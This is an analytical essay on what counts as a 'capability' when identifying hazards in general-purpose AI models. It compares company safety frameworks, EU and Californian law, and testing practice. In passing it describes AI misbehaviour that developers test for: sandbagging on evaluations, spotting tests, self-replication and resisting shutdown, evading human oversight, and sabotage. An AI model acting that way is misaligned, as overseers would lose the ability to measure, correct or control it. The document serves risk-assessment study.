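# What Counts as a Capability When Identifying Hazards in General-Purpose AI Models

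## Capabilities as a starting point for finding hazards

In capability-first hazard identification, analysts start with what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do and ask what harm each capability could enable. Many leading AI companies work mainly this way. Their safety frameworks concentrate on capabilities and pay less systematic attention to the settings in which people use the models, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026). The alternative is to start with a harm and work back to what a model would have to contribute to it. Both methods require a workable idea of what counts as a capability, but capability-first analysts need it at the first step, when they decide what to list.

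### General-purpose models

The maker of a spam filter can write down what the filter is for and who will use it, then list the ways it could fail those users, such as hiding an important message or letting a fraudulent one through. A general-purpose model has no single use to start from. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) defines it as a model that can perform a wide variety of tasks, or that developers can adapt to do so. The same model can draft letters, translate contracts, explain chemistry homework and repair computer programs. The tasks can also fall within a single field. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) counts a biology model that both solves chemical synthesis equations and generates treatment plans as general-purpose.

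This breadth comes from how developers train the models. In the stage of training that usually takes the most computing power, a model repeatedly predicts missing pieces of data, such as the next word of an encyclopaedia article, and an algorithm adjusts it to reduce its errors. Later stages steer it towards the tasks its developers have in mind. Developers don't specify in advance everything the finished model will be able to do, and they discover many of its capabilities by trying it out.

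Standard safety practice starts from a product's intended use, an approach that suits general-purpose AI models poorly. Ziosi and colleagues point out that what the most advanced systems can do depends on context, the prompt (the text a user gives the model), the tools connected to the model and the products other firms build around it. These tools and products are the reason for distinguishing a model from a system. The model is the mathematical engine, as GPT-4 was for the ChatGPT app. The system is the whole product, which may also contain a web browser or a filter that blocks certain answers.

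### Hazard, risk source and risk

Safety engineers distinguish between several terms that people often use interchangeably in everyday speech. In the case of a pan of hot oil on a stove, the oil is a hazard, which the *Risk Lexicon* (2021) from the UK's Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) defines as "a potential source of harm". The harm is the burn it could cause. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses the term "hazardous event" for what happens between the two, such as someone knocking the handle and tipping the pan over. Risk combines the probability of the burn with its severity, so the same oil poses a small risk in an empty kitchen but a large one within reach of a toddler. Turning the handle to the wall lowers the risk without changing the hazard.

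"Risk source" is a wider term than "hazard". It covers any element that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination with others. One example is two parents each believing that the other is watching the stove, a misunderstanding that causes harm only in combination with other elements. Ziosi and colleagues, following international standards, treat a hazard as one class of risk source, with an inherent property or state that can cause harm. They give high voltage and pathogens as examples. Poor data and unclear lines of authority are other kinds of risk source. Gipiškis and colleagues, however, take the two terms to mean essentially the same thing.

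It is unclear where a capability belongs in this scheme. According to Ziosi and colleagues, regulators increasingly list capabilities as risk sources, alongside propensities (what a model tends to do, as distinct from what it can do) and affordances (what a deployment lets it do, such as browse the web or spend money). Feakins and colleagues, who approach AI from safety engineering, instead give a model's capabilities relating to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as an example of a hazardous event. This seems inconsistent with their own definition, since an event is something that happens and a model has a capability whether or not anyone uses it. The comparison with hot oil also fails in practice, because capabilities are harder to measure. A cook can check the oil with a thermometer, but nobody has an instrument that measures a model's capabilities regardless of how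 the questions are phrased.

### Two directions of search

Suppose a developer trains a new model and finds it much better than the last one at spotting software bugs.

An analyst who starts from capabilities takes the model's improved ability to find software bugs and asks what else people could do with it. A company could repair its own product sooner. But some bugs are vulnerabilities, which let an outsider do things the software's owner never permitted, and a model that finds ordinary bugs may well find these too. The analyst therefore records the model's ability to find unrepaired vulnerabilities as a hazard, and considers afterwards who might exploit them and against whom.

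A colleague working threat-model-first starts from a harm, such as the theft of a small clinic's patient records, and writes a threat model describing who would cause it, the steps they would take and the resources they would use. The thief picks the clinic, finds a way in, locates the records and copies them unnoticed. For each step, the colleague asks what the thief can already do and what a model would have to add. Bug-finding is one way the model might help with one step. If such thieves usually get in with a stolen password, the new model changes little, however high its test score.

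The colleague will miss any harm that no threat model describes. The analyst who started from the capability might notice that volunteers who maintain a free software library could receive more machine-written bug reports than they have time to read, a harm that involves no thief. But this analyst has no clear point at which to stop looking. A skill as general as bug-finding could contribute to many harms, and ranking them requires the details about people and circumstances that a threat model supplies.

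Both directions have older counterparts in safety engineering. In a hazard and operability study, engineers take each parameter of a process, apply guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less", and ask what could cause each deviation and what would follow from it. For example, applying "more" to the number of bug reports would reveal the problem of the overworked volunteers. In a fishbone analysis, engineers work backwards from an event to its possible causes, drawing the event as the head of a fish and the causes as its bones. Ziosi and colleagues warn that such methods are harder to apply to general-purpose systems, because engineers developed them for bounded systems with predictable behaviour. A hazard and operability study also looks for departures from what the designers intended, and what they intend for a general-purpose model is very broad.

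The choice of words matters as much as the direction, because an analyst could describe the same improvement in at least three ways, and each description would lead to different questions.

| Description | What the analyst pictures | Question about harm |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging | A programmer repairing their own code | What if the model overlooks a fault, or adds one, and the programmer trusts it? |
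| Finding vulnerabilities | Anyone examining any software | Who learns of the flaw first, and can the owner repair it in time? |
| Cyber offence | An intruder with a target | Could the model help someone through a whole break-in, including the steps that involve no bugs? |

Each of these descriptions adds an interpretation to the test result. If the developer only counted how many planted mistakes the model found, calling the capability "debugging" assumes that the model can also repair them, and calling it "cyber offence" assumes that it can exploit them. The developer also cannot keep only the harmless description, because, as *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes, systems that can write working code also help people create malicious software.

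### "Dangerous capabilities" as a unit of assessment

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), written by 21 researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and research institutes, is the best-known early proposal for organising the search for hazards. It uses capability descriptions such as "cyber offence" and addresses harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It recommends that developers test separately whether a model has certain "dangerous capabilities" and whether it has the propensity to use them harmfully.

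"Model evaluation for extreme risks" proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it behaves in ways its developers did not intend. Developers can then judge a model without predicting who will use it and how, which is hard. Tests might already show whether the model has these capabilities, and developers can respond by delaying training, restricting release or tightening security. Companies later built their safety frameworks around capability thresholds that trigger safeguards.

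Shevlane and colleagues listed nine dangerous capabilities: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and whether someone is testing it) and self-proliferation (its ability to escape its developers' control and run further AI systems). They did not claim that the list was complete. They chose most of these capabilities because they would help someone exert influence or threaten security, and some because they would help a model evade human oversight. They left out generally useful skills, such as browsing the internet and understanding text, though they granted that these might matter for both purposes. They had therefore thought a good deal about harm before anyone ran a test, so the method starts less purely from capabilities than it appears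 to.

The entries also vary widely in scope, and some overlap. Cyber-offence includes discovering vulnerabilities, writing code to exploit them, making good decisions inside a network, evading detection and, for a model that works as a coding assistant, planting subtle bugs for later use. Self-proliferation overlaps with it, because a model might break out through a software vulnerability or raise money by ransomware. A model that became better at finding vulnerabilities would therefore advance under both headings. Long-horizon planning could contribute to nearly every other entry. A model qualifies under weapons acquisition if it could assemble a biological weapon "with human assistance", so part of the ability counted there is the human's.

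These problems do not defeat the proposal, which was meant to direct testing towards serious harms and did not need a tidy classification to do that. Shevlane and colleagues expected the riskiest cases to involve several capabilities in combination, and noted that a user, hired workers or other AI systems could sometimes supply a missing one. But if combinations matter most, a developer who assesses each entry separately may not learn how dangerous the model is as a whole.

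### A term without an agreed definition

The interim international report of May 2024, which governments commissioned after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, drew on 75 experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Bengio wrote in it that AI research still had no widely accepted definition of "capability". Part of the difficulty is that researchers observe only behaviour, meaning the outputs a system produces in a particular context, and form an impression of what the system can do from many such observations. If a model finds 70 of 100 planted bugs in a test, saying that it can find bugs goes beyond that result to programs it has not seen and prompts nobody has tried. Philosophers have long disputed what makes such claims true.

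An impression of a model's capabilities can also go out of date while the model stays the same. Shevlane and colleagues recall that GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, had existed for many months before researchers showed that it performed significantly better when prompted to write out its intermediate steps. New affordances can cause a similar problem. Bengio noted that a system connected to the internet and given a browser can retrieve information it couldn't reach before, so its capabilities have in effect grown without retraining.

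In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues write that there is also "no widely accepted taxonomy for capabilities", so policymakers have to piece together a picture from benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and scattered reviews. A definition would settle what makes something a capability, whereas a taxonomy would settle which capabilities there are and how they relate, so a field could agree on one without the other. Without an agreed taxonomy, researchers have no common way to decide whether "debugging" and "finding vulnerabilities" are two capabilities or one. Bengio and colleagues add that because results depend so heavily on the test items and the prompt, it is hard to prove with high confidence that a system cannot do some dangerous thing.

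### What a test measures

Teachers face a version of this problem when they test numerical reasoning. They cannot observe it directly, so they infer it from pupils' answers to word problems. A property inferred this way is called a construct, and construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct and not something else. A pupil who is new to the language may fail problems that she could solve if someone explained the wording. Another may remember the answers from last year's paper. The teacher can therefore misjudge both pupils' numerical reasoning even after adding up their marks correctly.

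The same errors arise with language models. Bengio and colleagues report that many models may have trained on benchmark questions, so a high score may partly reflect memory. Their accuracy on mathematics problems can drop significantly when researchers insert an irrelevant detail. It has also become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so testing a model can change the behavior an evaluator is trying to measure.

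Tests of the capabilities that matter for hazards are often less direct than tests of arithmetic. Shevlane and colleagues describe a Google DeepMind game called "Make-me-say", in which a model must get an unsuspecting conversation partner to say a word chosen in advance. A model that wins often can evidently steer a conversation, but no number of further rounds would show whether it could also talk people into acting against their own interests.

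Teachers know from experience which human abilities tend to go together. For example, a pupil who can answer expert-level science questions can also count the objects in a picture. Bengio and colleagues, drawing on evidence up to December 2025, describe leading AI systems that could answer such questions but struggled to count objects. An evaluator who sees a model succeed at one task therefore has weaker grounds than a teacher would for expecting it to succeed at another, and a model's failure at an easy task gives little assurance that it will fail at a hard one.

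### Four questions

An analyst who lists "this model has a cyber capability" as a hazard has to take a position on four questions, knowingly or not.

1. What kind of thing is a capability? It could be a summary of what a model has done so far, or a lasting property of the model that explains its successes and would be there even if nobody tested for it.
2. How finely should the analyst divide capabilities? Cyber offence could be one entry or a dozen, and the better choice depends on whether the component skills rise together and whether a developer can remove one without damaging the rest.
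3. What system has the capability? The bug-finder alone may fail where the same model succeeds with a debugging tool, a thousand attempts and an expert to pick out the good ones.
4. When has the capability appeared? The date might be the day a score crosses a line, the day someone discovers the prompt that brings the ability out, or the day a person first achieves something with the model that they could not have achieved without it.

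## What safety frameworks and laws call a capability

AI companies and legislators answer these questions whenever they set a capability threshold, a level of capability at which a developer must assess a model more closely or add safeguards. Some of the most detailed answers are in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The companies do not settle what "capability" means, so readers have to infer each company's meaning from the things it lists. For example, the glossary that Google DeepMind added in April 2026 defines "model" and three types of threshold, but not "capability".

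The lists change often. Anthropic issued version 3.4 of its policy in July 2026, the fifth version that year. Google DeepMind's version 3.1 dates from April 2026. OpenAI's version 2 dates from April 2025, and the company is replacing it. Most of that document goes back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced a broader approach after preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have crossed one of its highest thresholds. *Path to Astra*, published in September, still used version 2's definition of that threshold.

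### Five kinds of entry

The entries in these documents describe at least five kinds of thing.

| What the entry describes | Example | What an evaluator has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| A field of activity | OpenAI's "Cybersecurity" | How well the model performs across attack and defence |
| A task the model completes alone | OpenAI's Critical cybersecurity threshold: zero-day exploits "without human intervention" | Whether the model finishes the task |
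| Uplift to a named group | OpenAI's High biological and chemical threshold: "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, compared with 2021 tools | What novices achieve with the model and without it |
| An effect already achieved | Google DeepMind's acceleration threshold: "Has been used to accelerate AI development" | Whether AI progress sped up, and why |
| An ability joined to a tendency | OpenAI's "Sandbagging": an "ability and propensity" | Whether the model can distort its test results, and whether it does |

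OpenAI calls its broadest entries Tracked Categories. One of them, Cybersecurity, covers a model's ability to help with attack and defence. Almost any model that writes code has some of this ability, so OpenAI sets two thresholds for each category. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and Critical if it presents a meaningful risk of a new route to such harm with no ready precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

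OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity comes closest to what most people would call something a model can do. A model meets it if it can produce working zero-day exploits (attacks on software flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about) for many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new attack strategy when given only a broad goal. For the exploits, OpenAI specifies a "tool-augmented model", so the test covers the model together with whatever tools the testers connected to it.

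Uplift is the difference a model makes to what a given person can achieve, measured against a baseline that varies between developers. OpenAI compares novices who have the model with novices who have unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI. For novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic suggests a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Help that a 2023 chatbot could already give therefore counts as uplift for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but not on Anthropic's suggested baseline. Fixing a year is useful because, if developers compared each new model only with the one before, a series of small improvements could add up to substantial help for novices without any single model providing much uplift. Whether a model meets an uplift threshold also depends on who is using it, since the same model may help a novice a great deal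 and an experienced virologist hardly at all.

Google DeepMind's acceleration threshold is worded in the past tense, so it depends on what a model has already done. Two identical copies of a model could fall on different sides of it if one has spent months doing AI research and the other has sat unused. With weapons or cyber attacks, outsiders may work harder at getting dangerous performance out of a model than its evaluators did. Google DeepMind doesn't expect anyone to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does itself, so it treats its own rate of progress as evidence. However, this evidence arrives only after the acceleration has begun. OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement allows for evidence from before or after that point. One sufficient condition, which OpenAI calls a leading indicator, is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The other, a lagging indicator,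 is a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, at a pace the model could sustain for several months.

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI describes sandbagging as intentionally underperforming. Shevlane and colleagues had recommended testing what a model can do separately from what it tends to do. OpenAI combines the two in sandbagging, which suits the purpose, because a model that could underperform but never does doesn't distort the test results. Sandbagging is still an odd item for a list of capabilities, since a developer could remove it by changing the model's tendencies without removing any skill.

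At least one threshold depends on what the evaluators know. Google DeepMind introduced Tracked Capability Levels in April 2026 for risks of significant but not severe harm. A model reaches the level for stealth and situational awareness when those abilities are good enough that the company "cannot rule out" the model significantly undermining human control. The same model could therefore fall below the threshold if the company had better evidence.

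The model in the earlier example, which is much better than its predecessor at finding software bugs, has advanced in OpenAI's Cybersecurity category. It reaches the High threshold if it can automate both finding and exploiting important vulnerabilities, or if it removes some other bottleneck that keeps attackers from working at scale. Google DeepMind's evaluators would have to judge whether it helps attackers enough to add expected harm "at severe scale", which depends partly on how fast software owners fix their products.

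### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI makes a capability a Tracked Category if the risk it creates meets five criteria.

1. **Plausible.** Someone can identify a causal path from the capability area to a severe harm.
2. **Measurable.** OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that "closely track" the potential for such harm.
3. **Severe.** At least one plausible threat model in the area ends in harm on the scale that OpenAI calls severe.
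4. **Net new.** Nobody could bring about the outcome, at that scale or cost or as that kind of actor, with existing tools such as those of 2021 and no frontier AI.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People feel the harm immediately, or it is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

Of OpenAI's criteria, measurability concerns the state of testing, and the others concern the harm. OpenAI does not require a capability to be a single thing inside the model, or its component skills to improve or decline together. Under these criteria, a capability is whatever a developer needs to monitor to foresee a particular kind of disaster.

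OpenAI treats biological and chemical capabilities as measurable. Its tests cover five stages of making a biological threat (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release) and include questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. They also cover the model's direct use of tools, such as ordering materials over the internet. These tests are proxies, and deciding whether they closely track the potential for an attack takes judgement. OpenAI cannot check the scores against a record of AI-assisted attacks that killed thousands, because the criterion is meant to identify dangerous capabilities before the first such attack. It can consult experts and use laboratory studies with people, both of which it lists among the "deep dives" that validate its automated tests.

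The criterion excludes nuclear and radiological capabilities, which OpenAI moved to a second list called Research Categories. It did so partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and it also pointed to physical barriers such as access to fissile material. The move therefore doesn't show that a nuclear attack would be less serious. OpenAI put autonomous replication, a model's ability to survive and spread without its developer's control, on the same list because it considered the threat models for it too immature.

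Requiring measurability is reasonable when deciding what to monitor, because a threshold that nobody can test for would never trigger a safeguard, or would trigger one arbitrarily. But someone identifying hazards also needs to know about dangers that nobody can yet measure. The Research Categories partly meet this need, since OpenAI has committed to developing threat models and tests for them. It would be a mistake to read the three Tracked Categories as a list of the most dangerous things a model could do.

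Outsiders also struggle to check whether OpenAI applies the criterion well. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the framework contains almost nothing about the evaluations. Those appear in the system cards that OpenAI publishes with its models, and the post considers them mixed in quality.

### Dividing autonomy and dropping persuasion

Before April 2025, OpenAI tracked "Model Autonomy" as one category. Version 2 divided it into three.

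- AI self-improvement is a model's ability to accelerate AI research, including research that increases its own capability. It became a Tracked Category.
- Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, sufficient for something like a cyberattack, without human direction. It became a Research Category.
- Autonomous replication and adaptation is the ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources. It also became a Research Category.

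OpenAI said it separated self-improvement from the others because it presents a distinct risk, a rapid and hard-to-track acceleration in what AI can do, and because OpenAI measures it with different evaluations. These are sensible reasons for an organisation to divide up its work, but they aren't evidence that the abilities are separate in the model. A model that can run a month-long research project without supervision has probably also become better at running a month-long intrusion.

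The definitions of the new categories refer to one another. Long-range autonomy means enough autonomy to realise a High threat model, so its meaning depends on where OpenAI sets its other thresholds. Autonomous replication counts only if the model causes severe harm without using capabilities from other Tracked Categories. This condition removes the overlap with hacking in Shevlane and colleagues' list, since a model that raised money through ransomware would count under cybersecurity. The replication category therefore describes an unusual model, one that causes a catastrophe through crime without doing any serious hacking.

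OpenAI sorts capabilities into separate categories but recognises that they interact, and its safeguards partly account for this. In its cybersecurity threshold, it warns that a model combining cyber skill with long-range autonomy might bypass OpenAI's containment controls, which would compromise its ability to track and reduce every other risk. When a model reaches High or Critical capability in any Tracked Category, OpenAI must also report on its safeguards against a misaligned model, one that might cause harm on its own initiative.

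OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, writing that persuasion risks did not fit its criteria and that many of them require society-wide solutions. It instead prohibits using its products to manipulate political views, campaign or lobby, and investigates misuse. OpenAI didn't say which criterion persuasion failed, but the most likely seem to be severity and the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. A shift in public opinion across thousands of conversations might do serious damage without an identifiable moment of harm or a measurable death toll.

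In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key risk areas. He also defended treating unknown dangers as their own category without having to identify them first, which he called "the whole point". This is a serious objection to using the criteria to identify hazards, because a danger that nobody has thought of has no identified causal path and so fails the plausibility test by definition.

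Google DeepMind chose differently on persuasion and keeps a threshold for "harmful manipulation". A model reaches it if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, and severe harm could reasonably result. The company labels the threshold exploratory and expects that it may change considerably. The two companies disagree about which harms belong in a framework of this kind. They could accept the same measurements of how persuasive a model is and still disagree, so experiments on persuasion would not by themselves settle the matter.

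OpenAI also removed the two lowest levels of its old scale, Low and Medium, because it did not use them in its operations. Mowshowitz replied that the lower levels had helped people think about how models differ, by giving a scale that ran from no danger up to Critical. With only High and Critical left, a model approaching High receives the same classification as one nowhere near it.

### What developers test

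OpenAI tries to measure the full capability that an attacker could extract from a model. Getting a model to perform at its best is called elicitation. Testers use a different setup from most customers, with the most capable settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and the best available scaffolding (software that gives the model tools, memory or a loop in which to act). If OpenAI intends to release the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), testers should also try training the model further, because anyone who obtains the weights could do the same.

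OpenAI regards the result of any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". Better prompts and scaffolding may later produce a higher result. A lower bound can show that a model has crossed a threshold, but can't show that it hasn't. Still, if a model's scores on the automated tests stay below preset levels, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model does not have High capability and recommend no further action. OpenAI says that it takes the uncertainty into account and reassesses when techniques change. A finding that a model is below the threshold is therefore best understood as a decision to proceed on the evidence so far.

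Google DeepMind also tests models with scaffolding and extra computing power, to approximate the systems that people will probably build with them. It sets "alert thresholds" somewhat below the capability levels that matter, to allow for progress between assessments. It counts two versions as the same model if their basic capabilities come mainly from the same foundational training run, but it still tests new versions. OpenAI may require a fresh assessment even when the model hasn't changed, for instance when it lets customers fine-tune the model for the first time. In practice, both companies attribute capabilities to a model together with the ways people can use it.

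### From paths to harm to a minimal set

Google DeepMind says it derives its main thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels, from threat models. The company first identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then defines each threshold as "the minimal set of capabilities" a model must possess to cause such harm.

Google DeepMind deems a model that reaches none of its thresholds to pose an acceptable risk, on the grounds that the model should lack the capabilities required to contribute substantially to serious harm. That inference from a "minimal" set of capabilities works only if every path to harm needs the capabilities in the set. A thief who wants a clinic's patient records, for example, has more than one path. One requires the ability to write convincing emails, to trick an employee into giving up a password, and the ability to search a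 network. Another requires the ability to find vulnerabilities and to search a network. Each path has its own minimal set, and the only capability they share, searching a network, isn't enough for either. An evaluator who checked only for vulnerability-finding would pass a model that could manage the theft by email, and nobody can check for a path that the threat modellers did not foresee.

The published thresholds do not list such sets. The cyber threshold, for example, is a level of uplift, defined as enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale. The component capabilities presumably appear in the tests that Google DeepMind runs against specific scenarios. The company also acknowledges that assessing risk will "necessarily involve" cross-cutting capabilities, and names agency, tool use, reasoning and scientific understanding. These contribute to nearly every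 path, and to most of the useful things a model does. Shevlane and colleagues left generally useful skills of this kind off their list.

Google DeepMind also considers general skills when deciding whether to reassess a model. It fully assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it. For later versions, it considers whether the model has meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance, and whether these could undermine its reasons for thinking the risk acceptable. The evidence for an increase includes the model's size, its origins, the kinds of data it handles and its performance on general capability benchmarks. The result of a reasoning test may therefore determine whether a new version is thoroughly tested for its ability to help with weapons.

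This avoids unnecessary testing if dangerous skills rise together with general ones. But the trigger might miss a version that became much better at virology while its general scores stayed flat. Google DeepMind may also run lighter versions of its specialised tests at this stage, which would partly address the problem, but it does not commit to doing so every time. How much these extra tests matter depends on how closely the skills of real models move together, which can be studied with benchmark statistics.

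### Anthropic's "capability or usage" thresholds

Anthropic's thresholds have moved furthest from describing the model alone. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. If a model reached certain Capability Thresholds, Anthropic had to move to a higher AI Safety Level, a fixed set of protective measures. In version 3.4, Anthropic lists the thresholds under a broader heading, "Capability or usage threshold", and recommends that developers that reach one make a strong argument that their systems are safe.

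The word "usage" is included mainly because of a threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for subterfuge and for pursuing goals on their own, such that catastrophic sabotage is plausible. A company could cross this threshold by giving an existing model access to its training code. Anthropic considers major AI companies the most likely place for this to happen in the near term, since a model there could influence how its successors are trained.

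The other thresholds have changed too. Anthropic (2026), in its log of policy updates, records that version 2.1 added a threshold for capabilities that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. A model now reaches the nearest equivalent if a well-resourced team could use it to design and deploy a new chemical or biological weapon that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic revised this wording in May 2026 to match more closely the threat it was worried about, which changed the capability it was looking for even if the models had not changed.

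In AI research, version 2.1 separated the ability to fully automate entry-level research work from the ability to dramatically accelerate progress. A developer now meets the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress reaches double its previous rate for reasons that plausibly include automation. In Anthropic's example of doubling, developers normally use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient each year, so effective scale grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9 in one year and 9 × 9 = 81 in two. Doubling the rate means growing by a factor of 81 in one year, not 18.

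Anthropic added this clarification because people could have read the earlier wording as a doubling of researchers' productivity, which does not necessarily double the rate of progress. Progress can also speed up because of extra staff or computing power. Anthropic therefore has to judge whether the increase is plausibly due to automation instead, which it cannot determine by testing the model.

### Starting from outcomes

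Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 explicitly takes the outcome-led approach. OpenAI credits it as a partial source for its own five criteria. The framework starts with catastrophic outcomes Meta wants to prevent, such as the automated compromise of a well-protected corporate network. It then describes threat scenarios that could produce each outcome and works back to the capabilities that would enable those scenarios. A model reaches the highest level if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a scenario. The word "uniquely" makes the threshold depend on what else is available. If a rival releases a comparable model first, Meta's model may no longer be the only means, even though its capabilities have not changed.

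The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI, has analysts consider three dimensions: the environment in which people deploy a model, the source of the threat, and the capability that enables harm. Analysts then set "red lines", which mark what is intolerable, and "yellow lines", which give early warning. For the thief and the clinic, the environment would include the clinic's network, the source would be the thief, and the enabling capability might be finding vulnerabilities. Analysts therefore have to write down the circumstances that Google DeepMind and OpenAI mention in passing in their uplift thresholds. They still have to decide how finely to divide the capabilities.

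### European and Californian law

Legislators had to decide which models a law should cover before anyone had tested them thoroughly. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on general-purpose models with systemic risk, and a model is classed as one if it has "high-impact capabilities". The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The definition specifies no task, field or harm. It is also relative, so on a literal reading a model could lose its high-impact capabilities simply because competitors released better models.

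To make the definition workable, the European law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ basic arithmetic operations to train it, though a developer may argue that its model is an exception. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act also uses computing power to decide which models it covers, but its threshold is ten times higher. A developer knows this figure in advance and can report it to officials, but it is a poor guide to which hazards the model poses. Under the European law, the Commission may also consider how many users a model has, which measures its reach rather than its abilities.

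The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail. Companies may follow it to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter divides the sources of systemic risk into capabilities, propensities and affordances, the classification that Ziosi and colleagues describe regulators as adopting. The capabilities include offensive cyber skills, long-horizon planning and evading human oversight. The propensities include a tendency to hallucinate and a lack of reliability. Affordances and related sources include access to tools, the release strategy and the number of users.

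This separation would make several of the companies' entries clearer. An assessor could record sandbagging once as an ability and once as a tendency, and could list a model's access to a company's training code as an affordance. Some ambiguity would remain, because the Code lists tool use as a capability and tool access as an affordance, but an assessor can only observe how well a model uses a web browser by giving it one. The Code's capabilities also range from controlling physical systems to learning new tasks, so it offers no more guidance than the companies do on how finely to divide them.

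The legal and company classifications now influence each other. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to explain how its practices align with the Code and with California's law. It still described the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of its approach, so what OpenAI chose to track for its own purposes also shapes how it explains itself to regulators.

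### Which comes first, the category or the threat model?

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. Almost all the companies lacked, among other things, any systematic way to identify unknown risks.

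One of their criticisms is that OpenAI derives its threat models from its choice of categories, when the threat models should determine the categories. By OpenAI's own account, two of its five criteria require a causal path and a plausible threat model before a capability can become a Tracked Category. But OpenAI also writes that it develops and maintains a threat model "for each Tracked Category", and it uses this more detailed model to identify specific risks and set thresholds. Both accounts can be correct, since OpenAI admits a category based on a rough idea of the harm, then does the detailed work within that category. The criticism still has force, because a harm that falls between two categories, or requires some capability in each, may never receive detailed threat modelling.

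A similar criticism applies to version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework. The company says that it derives capabilities from paths to harm, but it first chose its risk domains on the basis of early research and then developed scenarios and thresholds for each one. It does undertake to keep looking for further domains. The two companies therefore differ less than their descriptions suggest, and neither works only from harms to capabilities or only the reverse.

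*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for Artificial Intelligence* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) offers a more systematic way to search for hazards. It adapts methods from industries such as nuclear power and aerospace, where engineers estimate the probability of an accident by tracing the chains of events that could lead to it. Its hazard analysis begins with a taxonomy of "aspects" of an AI system, including capabilities, domain knowledge and affordances. Analysts work forwards from these aspects to possible harms to society, and backwards from the harms to the aspects.

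The separate heading for domain knowledge is useful. OpenAI's "Biological and Chemical" category includes both access to expert knowledge and assistance with laboratory work, and its "Cybersecurity" category combines knowledge of software with the ability to act on it. For the bug-finding model, an analyst using Wisakanto and colleagues' headings could list the ability to trace a fault through a long program as a capability, familiarity with the software that clinics use as domain knowledge, and a connection to a clinic's network as an affordance. A developer might change any of these without the others, for example by disconnecting the network or leaving certain documents out of the training data. It is less certain that a language model's knowledge and skill can be separated this clearly, since the same training produces both.

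## Philosophical accounts of what it is for a model to have a capability

The companies' frameworks set thresholds for capabilities without defining "capability." Philosophers have argued for more than a century about what it means for a person to be able to do something. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) apply that work to AI models.

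Philosophical accounts of capability analyse sentences of the form "M is able to X", where M is a particular model and X is a capability, such as "GPT-4 is able to pass the bar exam". Such claims are general, just as saying that a baseball player can hit a home run doesn't mean that she will hit the next pitch. They also don't imply that the model is an agent with wishes. People say that a warmer atmosphere is able to hold more moisture without implying that it wants to.

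### Choosing a test and its conditions

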